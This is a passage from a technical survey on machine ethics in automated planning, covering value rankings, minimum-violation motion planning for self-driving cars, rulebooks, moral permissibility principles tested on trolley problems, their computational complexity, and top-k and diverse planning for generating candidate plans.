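| Do the values conflict? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is a given contraction minimal by inclusion? | PSPACE-complete |
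| Does any plan of at most $k$ steps beat a given plan? | PSPACE-complete |

To test whether a contraction is minimal, a program first checks that some plan satisfies all the values the contraction keeps. It then puts back the dropped values one at a time and checks that each causes a conflict. It doesn't need to try pairs, because if two values could be put back together, each could be put back alone. Testing the blood robot's contraction, which drops "no delay", takes only two checks, but each requires solving a full planning problem.

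The last question in the table is the test for non-dominance. The algorithm in Grandi and colleagues' proof generates every plan of up to $k$ steps and compares each with the given one, keeping only two plans in memory. They overlook that a plan can be exponentially long when $k$ is large, but the result still holds because a program can generate a plan one step at a time without storing it. The hardness also depends on such long plans. If a robot considers only plans of up to, say, twenty steps, a better plan is a short proof that one exists, which puts the question in NP.

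Grandi and colleagues accept that a robot often won't be able to guarantee that its plan is non-dominated, and they call for approximate methods.

### Breaking the rules as little as possible

Researchers in motion planning, which computes how a vehicle or robot should move through continuous space, have worked on a similar problem. For example, traffic rules conflict when a broken-down car blocks a lane. Tumova, Reyes Castro and colleagues looked for routes that satisfy the most important parts of a specification when no route satisfies all of it, in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013). *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) calls this problem minimum-violation synthesis and gives each rule a penalty for breaking it.

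Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, measure how badly a route breaks a rule. They ask which pieces of the route one would have to delete for the rest to obey the rule, and choose the pieces with the shortest total duration. The "level of unsafety" is that duration multiplied by the rule's weight:

$$\lambda = w \cdot \min_{I} \sum_{i \in I} d_i,$$

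where $d_i$ is the duration of piece $i$ and $I$ ranges over the sets of pieces whose removal leaves a lawful route. For lane changes, they charge a fixed amount per crossing instead. They add up the levels of unsafety for rules in the same priority class and rank the classes strictly.

In simulations of a self-driving car, staying off the pavement has the highest priority, followed by not crossing a solid centre line. The third priority class contains two rules: drive in the correct direction (weight 1) and don't cross a dotted centre line (weight 10). In one scenario, two obstacles stood in the car's lane. Without the dotted-line rule, the car returned to its lane between the obstacles. With the rule, it stayed on the wrong side until it had passed both, which scored 84.1, compared with 87.4 for returning in between (lower is better). The planner can therefore trade wrong-way driving against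 lane changes, but reducing either never justifies driving on the pavement.

The car has to reach its destination, and the planner minimizes violations only among routes that get there. The same rule would make the blood robot use its horn next to the operating theatre if the person in the way couldn't hear. Grandi and colleagues' robot would stay where it was. Making the goal compulsory suits a car that can always take a slow detour, but not a robot for which giving up would be the better choice.

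The planner ranks travel time last, after all the rules. In another scenario, it found a route with a third-class score of 28.3 after a minute of computation, and after two minutes it found a much longer one that scored 1.6. Reyes Castro and colleagues also ran the method on a self-driving golf cart at the National University of Singapore, where it travelled at about 10 km/h and overtook a stalled car by moving into the oncoming lane.

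### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a more general system that the company nuTonomy used in its self-driving cars. A rule in a rulebook is a function that gives each possible outcome a score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. The score for a 45 km/h speed limit could be the time the car spends above the limit, perhaps multiplied by its greatest excess speed. The score for harming people could be the kinetic energy a collision transfers to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid hitting someone will still slow down as much as possible.

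The designer can give two rules equal rank or leave their relative priority open. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ scores worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which $x$ scores better. When every score is 0 or 1 and the rules fall into ranked levels, this ordering is the same as Grandi and colleagues' inclusion ordering.

Suppose an obstacle partly blocks the road and the car has four possible routes.

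| Route | Blocked? | Leaves its lane? | Too close to the obstacle? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | second shortest |
| c | no | yes | no | second longest |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

Getting through matters most and route length matters least, but the designer hasn't ranked lane-keeping against clearance. Route a is then the worst, and c is better than d, but b can't yet be ranked against c or d. If the designer ranks lane-keeping above clearance, b becomes the best route, and the reverse ranking makes c the best.

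Censi and colleagues leave such gaps on purpose. They want regulators to set the important priorities after a public debate and manufacturers to settle the rest. They prove that three kinds of change preserve every existing strict preference: ranking two rules that had no order, merging rules of equal rank into one score (for example, a weighted sum), and adding a new rule below all the others. Adding a rule anywhere else can overturn earlier decisions, so a country that adds an important local rule has to recheck the whole rulebook.

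The cars' production code had about 15 rules. Covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take an estimated 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups.

The order of the rules can determine which vehicle a car hits. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues gave the planner data in which two oncoming vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one of them in the car's own lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s with limited braking, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority over avoiding others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side of the road, at a higher speed than if it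 had swerved. Because the ranking is strict, it would do the same however large the difference in speed.

### When a tiny gain outweighs everything below it

Under a strict ranking, even the smallest difference at a higher level outweighs any difference at lower levels. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two rules, where lower scores are better. A route that scores 3.005 on the more important rule and 100 on the other beats a route that scores 3.006 and 2, even though a difference of 0.001 may not matter in practice.

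A yes-or-no test avoids this form of the problem, but it doesn't fit values that a robot can satisfy by degrees. At morality level 3, the blood robot will accept any delay to avoid annoying one person for a moment. The action model treats "delayed" as a single fact, so it doesn't distinguish ten seconds from an hour. And once the robot has annoyed one person, it has already broken "never annoying", so it has no reason under that value to avoid annoying anyone else on the way.

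A designer can partly fix this within the system by replacing one value with several thresholds, such as "annoy nobody", "annoy at most two people" and "annoy at most ten". A plan that meets a strict threshold also meets the looser ones, so inclusion can always compare two plans at the level containing these values, provided no other values share that level. The designer has to add facts to count the annoyed people.

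Halder and colleagues sort numerical scores into bands. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h or by 1 km/h might fall in the same band, and exceeding it by 10 km/h in a higher one. If two routes fall in the same band on an important rule, the robot uses the next rule to choose between them.

It may seem simpler to ignore any difference below some tolerance, but this can produce a cycle. Suppose the tolerance on the more important rule is 0.5, and three routes have these scores:

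| Route | More important rule | Less important rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 |

Routes A and B differ by only 0.4 on the more important rule, which is within the tolerance, so the less important rule decides and B wins. C beats B for the same reason. But A and C differ by 0.8, which exceeds the tolerance, so the more important rule decides and A wins. Every route therefore loses to another. Fixed bands can't produce such cycles because they give each route a definite place in the ranking.

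Bands only partly answer the objection. Two almost equal scores can still decide the choice if they fall on either side of a boundary. Halder and colleagues also give a score of exactly zero its own band, so the slightest breach of an important rule still outweighs everything ranked below it. Bands can also reverse the original order. If two routes involve amounts of speeding in the same band, the robot may choose the one with more speeding because it does better on a lower-ranked rule. In 10,000 simulated problems, finer bands brought the results closer to those of the strict ranking, so a designer who uses bands to avoid that ranking's sensitivity wouldn't want them too fine.

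### Weights instead of ranks

An alternative is to add up weighted penalties. This takes into account how badly each value is violated, so a large loss on a minor value can outweigh a tiny gain on a major one. But Halder and colleagues point out that suitable weights vary between situations and are easy to misread.

If each rule has finitely many possible scores, large enough weights reproduce a strict ranking exactly. For the blood robot at morality level 3, penalties of 6 for danger, 3 for annoyance and 1 for each missed goal give the same results as counting. Annoying someone and missing both goals adds up to 5, so even together they can't outweigh danger.

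Halder and colleagues speed up the search by having the planner minimize a single weighted sum. In their example of overtaking a broken-down vehicle, collisions have weight 32, lack of progress has weight 4 and leaving the lane has weight 1. The worst possible scores on progress and lane-keeping are 6 and 3, which add 4 × 6 + 1 × 3 = 27 points to the sum. This is less than 32, so no combination of the two can outweigh a collision.

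The usual method for strict rankings optimizes the most important rule, holds that result fixed, and then optimizes the next rule. On 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios with 12 rules, this method took 4.9 seconds on average and failed to find a solution in 51.3% of cases. The single-number method took 0.38 seconds, and when both methods succeeded, their solutions were almost equally good.

Without bands, fixed weights generally cannot reproduce a strict ranking of rules. In *Lexicographic Descent*, Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) note that when scores can be any real numbers, no formula that combines two scores into one number can do so. Their planner starts with weights that let every rule influence the search, then gradually shrinks the weights of the less important rules. This avoids optimizing one rule at a time, which can commit the car to a plan too early. In 15 versions of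 a scene where another vehicle cuts in and brakes, the one-at-a-time method always stayed behind that vehicle. The new method changed lanes in 14 and found the better plan in 13.

That count depends on Penlington and colleagues' choice to ignore differences below 0.001 on each rule. Averaged over the 15 versions, their method did worse on the two most important rules, avoiding collisions and staying on the correct carriageway. In one version, the other vehicle pushed the car onto the shoulder.

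When weights are too small to enforce a ranking, a robot's behaviour depends heavily on the size of the penalty for a violation. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, simulated a robot arm that pushes a cube between opposite cells of a three-by-three grid with a forbidden centre. One version of the planner discarded any action it predicted would break the law. Another allowed such actions but penalised each one by 6.7 centimetres, half the width of a cell, so it would cross the centre whenever this brought the cube more than 6.7 centimetres closer to its goal.

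The version that discarded illegal actions obeyed the law in 64.7% of 400 runs, 5.9 times as often as a planner with no law. Adding a margin for errors in predicting the cube's position raised this to 88.7%. The version that penalized violations reached its goal far more often than it obeyed the law. A larger penalty would have prevented more crossings, but the designer would have had to decide how many centimetres of progress should offset one violation.

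## When is a whole plan morally permissible?

The previous section's methods compare plans by which rules they break and how badly. Many moral principles also depend on how a harm comes about, for example whether the robot caused it or used it to reach its goal. Philosophers usually state these principles for single actions, but a robot that applied them to each action separately would make mistakes.

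Suppose a care robot can wake a patient and then give her medicine. Waking her counts as −1, and her having the medicine counts as +4. If the robot picks the best action at each step, it compares waking her (−1) with waiting (0), so it always waits. But the whole plan is better than waiting, because its total is 3. Judging each action separately can also make a harmful plan look acceptable. Closing a window to keep out the rain is harmless, and so is lighting a gas heater, but together they can fill the room with fumes.

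*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) therefore defines six principles that apply to whole plans. Its action models include events that happen by themselves at fixed times. The designer gives every fact and action a utility, a number that is negative if the fact or action is morally bad. The utility of a state is the sum of the utilities of all the facts true in it.

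### Two trolley cases

Lindner and colleagues test the principles on two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment that goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge, which stops the trolley but kills him. Many people accept pulling the lever and reject pushing the man, although both actions kill one person and save five.

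In the switch model, pulling the lever changes only the lever. At step 1 the trolley enters whichever track the lever selects, and at step 2 it kills whoever is there. In the footbridge model, pushing the man changes his state from "on the bridge" to "dead on the track". If he is still on the bridge at step 1, the trolley kills the five.

The goal in both models is for the five to survive. Their survival has utility 5 and their deaths −5, while the one man's survival and death have utilities 1 and −1. Pushing is bad in itself, with utility −1, but pulling is neutral. In both models, acting therefore leads to a final state worth 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing leads to one worth 1 − 5 = −4.

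### Six principles

In the following definitions, a bad fact is one with negative utility.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if |
|---|---|
| Deontology | none of its actions has negative utility |
| Utilitarianism | no reachable state has a higher utility than the plan's final state |
| Do-no-harm | skipping some of its actions would not have avoided any bad fact in the final state |
| Asimovian | no other course of action would have avoided any bad fact in the final state |
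| Do-no-instrumental-harm | no bad fact in the final state is a means to the goal |
| Double effect | it meets the five conditions below |

The principle of double effect is an old attempt to explain when an action with both good and bad effects is acceptable. In Lindner and colleagues' version, a plan must meet these conditions:

1. It satisfies deontology.
2. At least one part of the goal has positive utility.
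3. No part of the goal has negative utility.
4. It satisfies do-no-instrumental-harm.
5. The final state has positive utility.

The definitions give the following verdicts, where "yes" means permissible. Doing nothing gets the same verdict in both cases.

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | yes | no | yes |
| Utilitarianism | yes | yes | no |
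| Do-no-harm | no | no | yes |
| Asimovian | no | no | no |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | yes | no | yes |
| Double effect | yes | no | no |

Three principles match the common intuition that pulling is acceptable and pushing isn't, but for different reasons. Under deontology, pushing is wrong because the designer has labelled it bad. Under do-no-instrumental-harm, it is wrong because the man's death is what saves the others. Under double effect, it is wrong for both reasons.

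The Asimovian principle is named after Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. It leaves the bystander with no permissible option, because someone he could have saved dies whatever he does. It is stricter than do-no-harm because it compares a plan with other courses of action, including skipping part of the plan.

Utilitarianism is also very demanding in this form. It compares the plan with every state the robot could reach, even those that don't satisfy the goal. If someone asks a robot for coffee and the robot could do more good by tidying the stairs, every plan that only fetches the coffee is impermissible.

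### Did the plan cause the harm?

Do-no-harm uses a counterfactual test of what would have happened if the robot had left out part of its plan. A program removes some of the actions and replays the rest, skipping any whose preconditions no longer hold without the removed actions. The plan is permissible only if every bad fact in its final state is still true at the end of the replay, whichever actions are removed.

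Judging a plan requires comparing it with versions that skip some of its actions, as well as with doing nothing. Suppose a robot finds a smoke alarm switched off, switches it on, and later switches it off again because cooking has triggered it. The alarm is off at the end, just as if the robot had done nothing. But if the robot had skipped only the last action, the alarm would still be on, so the plan is impermissible. Lindner and colleagues want this result because the last action makes things worse when the robot takes it.

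Under the do-no-harm principle, the size of a harm doesn't matter. If the blood robot's designer counted both delay and annoyance as bad, neither of the robot's two plans would be permissible, because skipping "ask" avoids the delay and skipping "horn" avoids the annoyance. The robot would have to do nothing, which the principle always permits because an empty plan has no actions to skip.

### Was the harm a means?

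To test whether a harm was a means, the program keeps all the actions but deletes the harm from the effects of some of them. If the plan then fails to achieve part of the goal, the harm was a means to that part. In the switch case, the five survive even when the one man's death is deleted, so his death is a side effect. In the footbridge case, deleting "dead on the track" leaves the man on the bridge and the trolley kills the five, so his death is a means to saving them.

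If several actions have the same effect, the program has to try deleting that effect from every combination of them. Lindner and colleagues give two harmless examples. In one, a robot makes an object visible by switching on an electric light and lighting a candle, each of which illuminates the room. In the other, a light is on at the start, the goal is for it to be on at the end, and the robot presses a toggle switch twice.

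| Effect deleted from | Light and candle: is the object visible? | Toggle switch: is the light on? |
|---|---|---|
| neither action | yes | yes |
| the first only | yes | no |
| the second only | yes | no |
| both | no | yes |

A program that deleted one effect at a time would wrongly classify illuminating the room as not being a means to making the object visible. If it always deleted both effects, it would handle the light and candle correctly but not the toggle switch.

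*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) mainly develops a logic of belief and intention, but it also suggests a simpler definition of means for STRIPS plans. One fact is a means to a second fact if the first is a precondition of an action that comes before the action producing the second. In an earlier version of their paper, Lindner and colleagues object with the example of a robot that announces tea, serves Bob and then serves Alice. The announcement makes both of them want tea, and the robot can serve each person only if that person wants it. Since the robot serves Bob first, the definition counts his wanting tea as a means to Alice's having hers. The counterfactual test doesn't, because Alice would get her tea even if Bob wanted none.

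The counterfactual test can still give the wrong result if the action model leaves out a causal link. The blood robot's model has no link between the annoyance and the clear path, so the annoyance counts as a side effect. If the designer had written that the horn annoys people and that annoyed people step aside, the annoyance would count as a means, and the same plan would be impermissible.

The footbridge verdict is fragile in the same way. The man's body stops the trolley, and his death counts as a means only because the model combines "dead" and "on the track" in one fact. If these were separate facts, deleting his death would leave his body in the way, and the five would still survive. Do-no-instrumental-harm would then permit pushing him, and double effect would forbid it only because pushing has negative utility. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness.

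Lindner and colleagues construct a plan that do-no-harm permits and do-no-instrumental-harm forbids, although the second principle seems more lenient because it forbids only harms that serve a purpose. The plan's single action makes a neutral fact $p$ and a bad fact $h$ true. An event then achieves the goal if $p$ and $h$ are both true or both false, and it always makes $h$ true. Deleting $h$ from the action leaves only $p$ true, so the goal fails and $h$ counts as a means. Skipping the whole action leaves both facts false, so the event achieves the goal and still makes $h$ true. The harm was therefore unavoidable, and do-no-harm permits the plan.

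### How hard it is to check a plan

| Principle | Complexity of checking one plan |
|---|---|
| Deontology | polynomial time |
| Do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm, double effect | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism, Asimovian | PSPACE-complete |

To test a plan against deontology, a program only has to look up the utility of each action. The tests for harm and means are harder because there are so many combinations of actions. A plan with 20 actions has about a million subsets, and one with 40 has about a trillion. These tests are co-NP-complete, so no method can be fast in every case unless P equals NP.

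One of the two parts of the do-no-harm proof shows that deciding whether a plan is permissible is in co-NP, meaning that a "no" has a short proof. That proof only has to name the harm and the actions the robot should have skipped, because a computer can quickly replay the remaining actions.

The other part translates a standard NP-complete problem into the checking of a plan. The problem is to decide whether any choice of "true" and "false" for the variables makes a logical formula true. Take the formula "($x$ or $y$) and (not $x$ or not $y$)". Every fact starts out false, and the plan has six steps:

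1. Make $x$ true.
2. Make $y$ true.
3. Mark the first bracket if it is true.
4. Mark the second bracket if it is true.
5. Achieve the goal, and make "safe" true if both brackets have marks.
6. Make "safe" false.

The only bad fact is that "safe" is false, and the full plan ends that way. Skipping step 6 isn't enough to avoid this. With $x$ and $y$ both true, the second bracket is false, so step 5 never makes "safe" true. But if the robot also skips step 1, $x$ stays false, both brackets are true, and the plan ends with "safe" true. Choosing which of the first two steps to skip amounts to choosing values for $x$ and $y$. The harm is therefore avoidable if and only if some choice of values makes the formula true, and a fast way of checking do-no-harm would also be a fast way of solving the formula problem. (The published proof has step 5 make the fact false, which must be a misprint, because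 then no choice of actions could avoid the harm.)

Double effect is no harder to check than do-no-instrumental-harm, because a program can check the other four conditions quickly. Utilitarianism and the Asimovian principle are harder to check because they depend on everything the robot could have done. A program has to solve a planning problem to find out whether another plan would have avoided a harm.

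*Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018), a student project at the University of Freiburg, reduces the work of checking do-no-harm while a planner is still building the plan. The program stores the state each shortened version of the plan leads to. When the planner adds an action, the program extends each version by one step instead of replaying it from the beginning. The number of versions still doubles with every added action.

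### Utilities and final states

The designer sets all the utilities, and some verdicts follow directly from those choices. Deontology permits pulling the lever only because the designer gave that action a utility of 0. Lindner and colleagues deliberately don't require an action's utility to match the utilities of its effects, since in deontology an act's permissibility doesn't depend on its consequences.

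Facts unrelated to a plan can change whether it meets the fifth condition of double effect. Lindner and colleagues explain the condition as requiring the good effects to outweigh the bad ones, but their definition adds up the values of all facts that are true in the final state. Suppose a robot fetches a newspaper (+1) and breaks a vase on the way (−3). The total is −2, so the plan fails the condition. If the model also includes a healthy cat asleep in the next room (+5), the total is 3 and the plan meets it. A designer could avoid this by comparing the final state with the result of doing nothing.

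Under every principle except deontology, harm doesn't count if it is gone by the end of the plan. A robot that locks a patient in her room for an hour can satisfy do-no-harm if it unlocks the door afterwards. To make such harm count, the designer has to add a fact that no action can delete, such as "has been locked in". The blood robot's model uses "annoyed" in this way.

### Harm compared with the initial state

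In *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), the designer decides whether temporary harm is acceptable. If a condition is true at the start, a "dont-disturb" constraint forbids any action that would make it false. A "restore" constraint requires only that the condition is true again at the end. Dont-disturb takes priority over the robot's goal, and the goal takes priority over restore.

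One example is a software agent that has to free disk space. Without constraints, it might delete irreplaceable files. With a dont-disturb constraint that every file must either exist or have a backup on tape, the planner detects a conflict when a possible step would delete a file that has no backup. It can then plan to back up the file first or look for something else to delete. If it finds no safe way to free the space, it has to refuse the order.

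These constraints and do-no-harm disagree about the smoke alarm.

| What happens to the alarm | Do-no-harm | Dont-disturb | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, then off, then on again | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| off, then on, then off again | forbidden | permitted | permitted |

Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints protect only what is true at the start, so a robot that finds the alarm off may leave it off. They can never conflict with one another, because doing nothing satisfies them all. They are also quick to check. When the planner adds an action, testing it against a constraint takes time proportional to the number of the action's effects times the length of the constraint.

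This simple comparison works because Weld and Etzioni assume that only the robot changes the world. In the switch case, the five people are alive at the start and die if the bystander does nothing. Comparing the outcome with the initial state would therefore mean blaming him for a harm that the trolley caused by itself.

### Harm as a chain of events

*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) uses the event calculus, a logic for describing which events occur and which facts are true at each time. Its program traces causal chains forward from an action. An event causes the facts it makes true, and those facts help cause any later event that has them as preconditions. Under the paper's version of double effect, an action is impermissible if such a chain leads through something bad to something good.

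Their example is a doctor choosing between three experimental treatments. The numbers are for 100 patients.

| Treatment | Cured | Dead | Unchanged | Score for helpfulness | Score for the right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Thirty of Gamma's 50 cures depend on organs from the 30 patients who died. If the doctor values helpfulness, each cure counts as 1 and each death as −1. Utilitarianism then permits only Gamma. The doctrine of double effect permits only Beta, because Alpha does more harm than good and Gamma uses deaths as a means. If the doctor instead values the right to life, every patient who survives counts as 1, even if the treatment did nothing for them. Utilitarianism then permits only Alpha, and double effect permits both Alpha and Beta. Berreby and colleagues keep the definition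 of "good" in a separate module, so changing it doesn't affect the causal reasoning.

Lindner and colleagues point out that the first version of this framework, in Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia's *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, has no counterfactual test. But such a test has its own weakness when a harm would have happened anyway. Suppose a robot breaks a vase that a falling shelf would have smashed a minute later. Skipping the robot's action wouldn't save the vase, so do-no-harm permits the plan. It would also permit the robot to kill a person whom the shelf was about to kill, which few people would accept. Following the chain of events gives the expected answer, because the chain leads directly from the robot's action to the death.

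The 2017 framework judges only single actions. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) extends it to plans and treats a failure to act as an event if the action was possible. A bystander who leaves the lever alone can therefore be a cause of the five deaths. The new version also distinguishes causing from enabling. If John harms Sam, he causes the harm, but if he tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John only enables Pat's action.

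This version adds counterfactual tests to the chains. Once the program has found a cause, it can check whether the outcome would have happened without it, whether anything else could have led to the outcome, and whether the outcome was avoidable. The program still identifies the robot that broke the vase as the cause, but it can also report that the vase would have broken anyway. Sarmiento and Bourgne (2022) continued this work with ACE, a framework for an ethical supervisor with separate modules for actions, causality and ethics.

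Lindner's later work dropped the counterfactual test. In Krarup, Lindner and colleagues' *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022), a plan causes a bad fact if one of its actions has that fact as an effect and the fact is true at the end. This makes do-no-harm easy to compile into an ordinary planning problem. For each bad fact, the compiler adds a second fact, "produced", which becomes true when an action brings about the bad fact and false when an action removes it. The goal requires that no bad fact is both true and "produced" at the end. A program can check this by replaying the plan once, however many actions it has.

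The simpler definition gives the expected answer for the man under the shelf, but it also counts harms that were already there. If the smoke alarm is already off and the robot presses its "off" button, then by this definition the robot has caused the alarm to be off. The definition also covers only direct effects. In the 2019 model of the switch case, pulling the lever changes only the lever, and the trolley kills the man, so under the simpler definition the bystander would cause no death. Krarup and colleagues' model of the case lists "one will die" as a direct effect of pulling the lever. This gives the same verdict as before, but only because the designer has already worked out that pulling the lever will kill the man.

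## How does a planner produce candidates to choose among?

A robot uses value rankings and moral principles to judge plans that already exist, so its choice can be no better than the best plan its planner finds. Lindner and colleagues note that research on classical planning has mostly aimed to find a single plan, either any plan that reaches the goal or the one with the lowest cost. Cost usually means time, distance or the number of steps. The lowest-cost plan is therefore a safe choice only if nothing else matters or the designer has included everything that matters in the costs.

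### A short list with no good plan on it

Asking the planner for several low-cost plans and filtering out those that break a rule can fail even when a good plan exists at only slightly higher cost.

Suppose a hospital robot has to take medicine, linen and a meal from a store to a patient's room at night. Loading each item takes one minute. The direct corridor takes two minutes but runs through a ward, where the robot wakes the patients. The service corridor takes five minutes and wakes nobody. The robot can also switch its lamp on or off at any point, which takes a minute and achieves nothing.

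The fastest plan takes five minutes and goes through the ward, while the fastest quiet plan takes eight minutes. But a planner counts each ordering of the same actions as a separate plan, and it also counts plans that waste time on the lamp.

| Total time | Plans through the ward | Quiet plans |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6 | 0 |
| 6 minutes | 30 | 0 |
| 7 minutes | 90 | 0 |
| 8 minutes | 210 | 6 |

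The 126 fastest plans all wake the patients. If the list contains only those, the filter deletes them all, and the robot wrongly concludes that it can't make the delivery quietly. Because of ties at eight minutes, the list must have at least 337 plans to guarantee a quiet one.

### Listing the cheapest plans

*Top-k planning* finds the $k$ lowest-cost plans. It guarantees only that no plan left off the list has a lower cost than any plan on it. With $k = 1$, this is ordinary cost-optimal planning. *Top-quality planning* instead finds every plan whose cost is within a set limit.

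*Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes three generations of top-k planners. One from 2014 extends A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. FORBID-k, from 2018, finds a plan, rewrites the problem so that this plan no longer counts as a solution, and searches again. SymK, from 2020, processes whole sets of states together and keeps searching after it reaches the goal. Abdelwahed and colleagues call SymK the state of the art and used it to test a program that guesses an agent's goal from its actions. In one block-stacking example, they generated five plans for the same goal and hid half the actions in each, and the program guessed correctly for only one. Plans for the same goal can evidently differ a great deal, and a conventional planner would have returned only one of these five.

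A longer list doesn't always help. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) points out that if a plan can contain a loop that adds no cost, there may be infinitely many optimal plans. If switching the lamp took no time, the hospital robot would have infinitely many five-minute plans, and no finite list of the fastest plans would include one that uses the service corridor.

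Planners can shorten the list by leaving out plans that resemble others. With a limit of eight minutes, the hospital robot's list shrinks as follows.

| What the planner leaves out | Plans on the list | Quiet plans |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 342 | 6 |
| plans that return to an earlier state | 162 | 6 |
| reorderings of a plan already listed | 5 | 1 |
| reorderings, and plans that add actions to a shorter plan | 2 | 1 |

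The last version gives exactly the two candidates the robot needs. *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (Katz, Lee and Sohrabi, 2024) combines such variants into a single problem. The designer specifies when one plan "dominates" another, and the planner may omit a plan only if a plan on the list dominates it.

However, the usual dominance relations can discard the plans that matter morally. Of the household robot's plans for the cat and the plants, (open, close, water) obeys the door rule and (open, water, close) breaks it. They contain the same actions, so a planner that ignores order may keep only the one that breaks the rule. Closing the door contributes nothing to the goal, so a planner that drops plans with unnecessary actions discards both in favour of (water, open), which leaves the door open. Apologies, warnings and tidying up are often unnecessary in this sense. A designer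 can avoid the problem by letting one plan dominate another only if both satisfy the same values.

Katz and colleagues also show how to prove that a list is complete. A program rewrites the planning problem to forbid every plan on the list and every plan that a listed plan dominates, then uses existing tools to certify that no remaining plan is within the cost limit. For the hospital robot, this would prove that the planner has missed no kind of plan that takes eight minutes or less, but the proof would not cover a nine-minute plan, even a much better one.

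### Looking for plans that differ

Diverse planning is the task of finding plans that differ from one another. *From Stories to Cities to Games* (2026) cites earlier research showing that this helps when people's preferences are hard to write into the model, which is often true of moral preferences. *Polyscene* (2026), which uses diverse planning to write scenarios for exercises, defines a solution as a set of at most $k$ plans within a cost limit. The set must either be as diverse as possible or meet a given diversity threshold.

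A common method is to generate a large pool of plans with a top-k or similar planner, then use a program to pick a subset whose members are far apart. One measure of the distance between two plans is the share of their distinct actions that appear in only one of them. The quiet plan and the fastest plan through the ward have five distinct actions between them and share three, all loading actions, so the distance is 2/5, or 0.4.

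This measure doesn't distinguish important differences from trivial ones. Suppose the robot also has a radio and a screen. A plan that switches on the lamp, the radio and the screen before driving through the ward shares four of seven actions with the fastest plan, so the distance between them is about 0.43. If the program starts with the fastest plan and adds the one furthest from it, it will choose two plans that wake the patients, even though the pool contains a quiet one. If the pool has no quiet plan, the program can't choose one, however it selects the subset.

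*Behaviour Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2024) replaces distances with features that the designer chooses. In its example, rovers collect soil, rock and images, and the designer cares about the order of collection and the number of rovers. Each combination of order and number is a "behaviour". Of two sets of three plans, set A scored higher than set B on the distance between actions (0.81 against 0.55) and between states (0.47 against 0.29), but A contained only two behaviours, while B contained three. The planner finds a plan, forbids every plan with that behaviour, and repeats this until no new behaviour is possible.

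A later version, by Abdelwahed, Toniolo and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic*, describes behaviours with temporal formulas and replaces the action model with a simulator, a program that computes the state after each action. Abdelwahed and colleagues compared this planner with a simple one that only avoided repeating the same plan, requesting five plans per problem. On the 104 problems that both solved, the new planner found 452 behaviours and the simple one 252. But the new planner took about ten times as long on those problems, and it solved only 108 of all 1,358 problems, compared with 201 for the simple one. It also drops states that contain no new fact or combination of facts, so it may stop before finding every behaviour.

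The features can be the robot's own values. The planner then needs only one plan for each largest set of values that a plan can satisfy together (what Grandi and colleagues call a minimal contraction). It can find them like this:

1. Find any plan and note which values it satisfies.
2. Put back the other values one at a time, keeping each one that some plan can satisfy along with those already kept. Save the resulting plan.
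3. Search for a plan that satisfies at least one value that each saved plan violates, and return to step 2. Stop when no such plan exists.

Suppose the hospital robot's values are to wake nobody and to arrive within six minutes. The planner might first save the plan through the ward. It then has to find a plan that wakes nobody, and it finds the one through the service corridor. A third plan would have to satisfy both values. No plan does, so the search ends with two candidates instead of 342.

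If the underlying planner is complete, meaning that it always finds a plan when there is one, then for every plan this method leaves out, some candidate satisfies at least the same values. Under either of Grandi and colleagues' rankings, at least one candidate is therefore as good as any plan the robot could have found. The method takes a lot of computation because each test in step 2 is a full planning problem, and there can be many candidates. If a robot has ten values and can satisfy any five of them but never six, the method must generate 252 plans.

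All the top-k and diverse planners above search only for plans that reach the goal, so refusing the task is never a candidate unless the designer makes the goal optional. The value-based method can include refusal if the goal is one of the values.

### Pruning forbidden actions during the search

In the hospital example, a planner that prunes every action that wakes patients will return the eight-minute plan first. Filtering the complete set of plans by the same rule would leave the same plans, but if the planner generates only a few of the fastest plans, all of them may wake patients.

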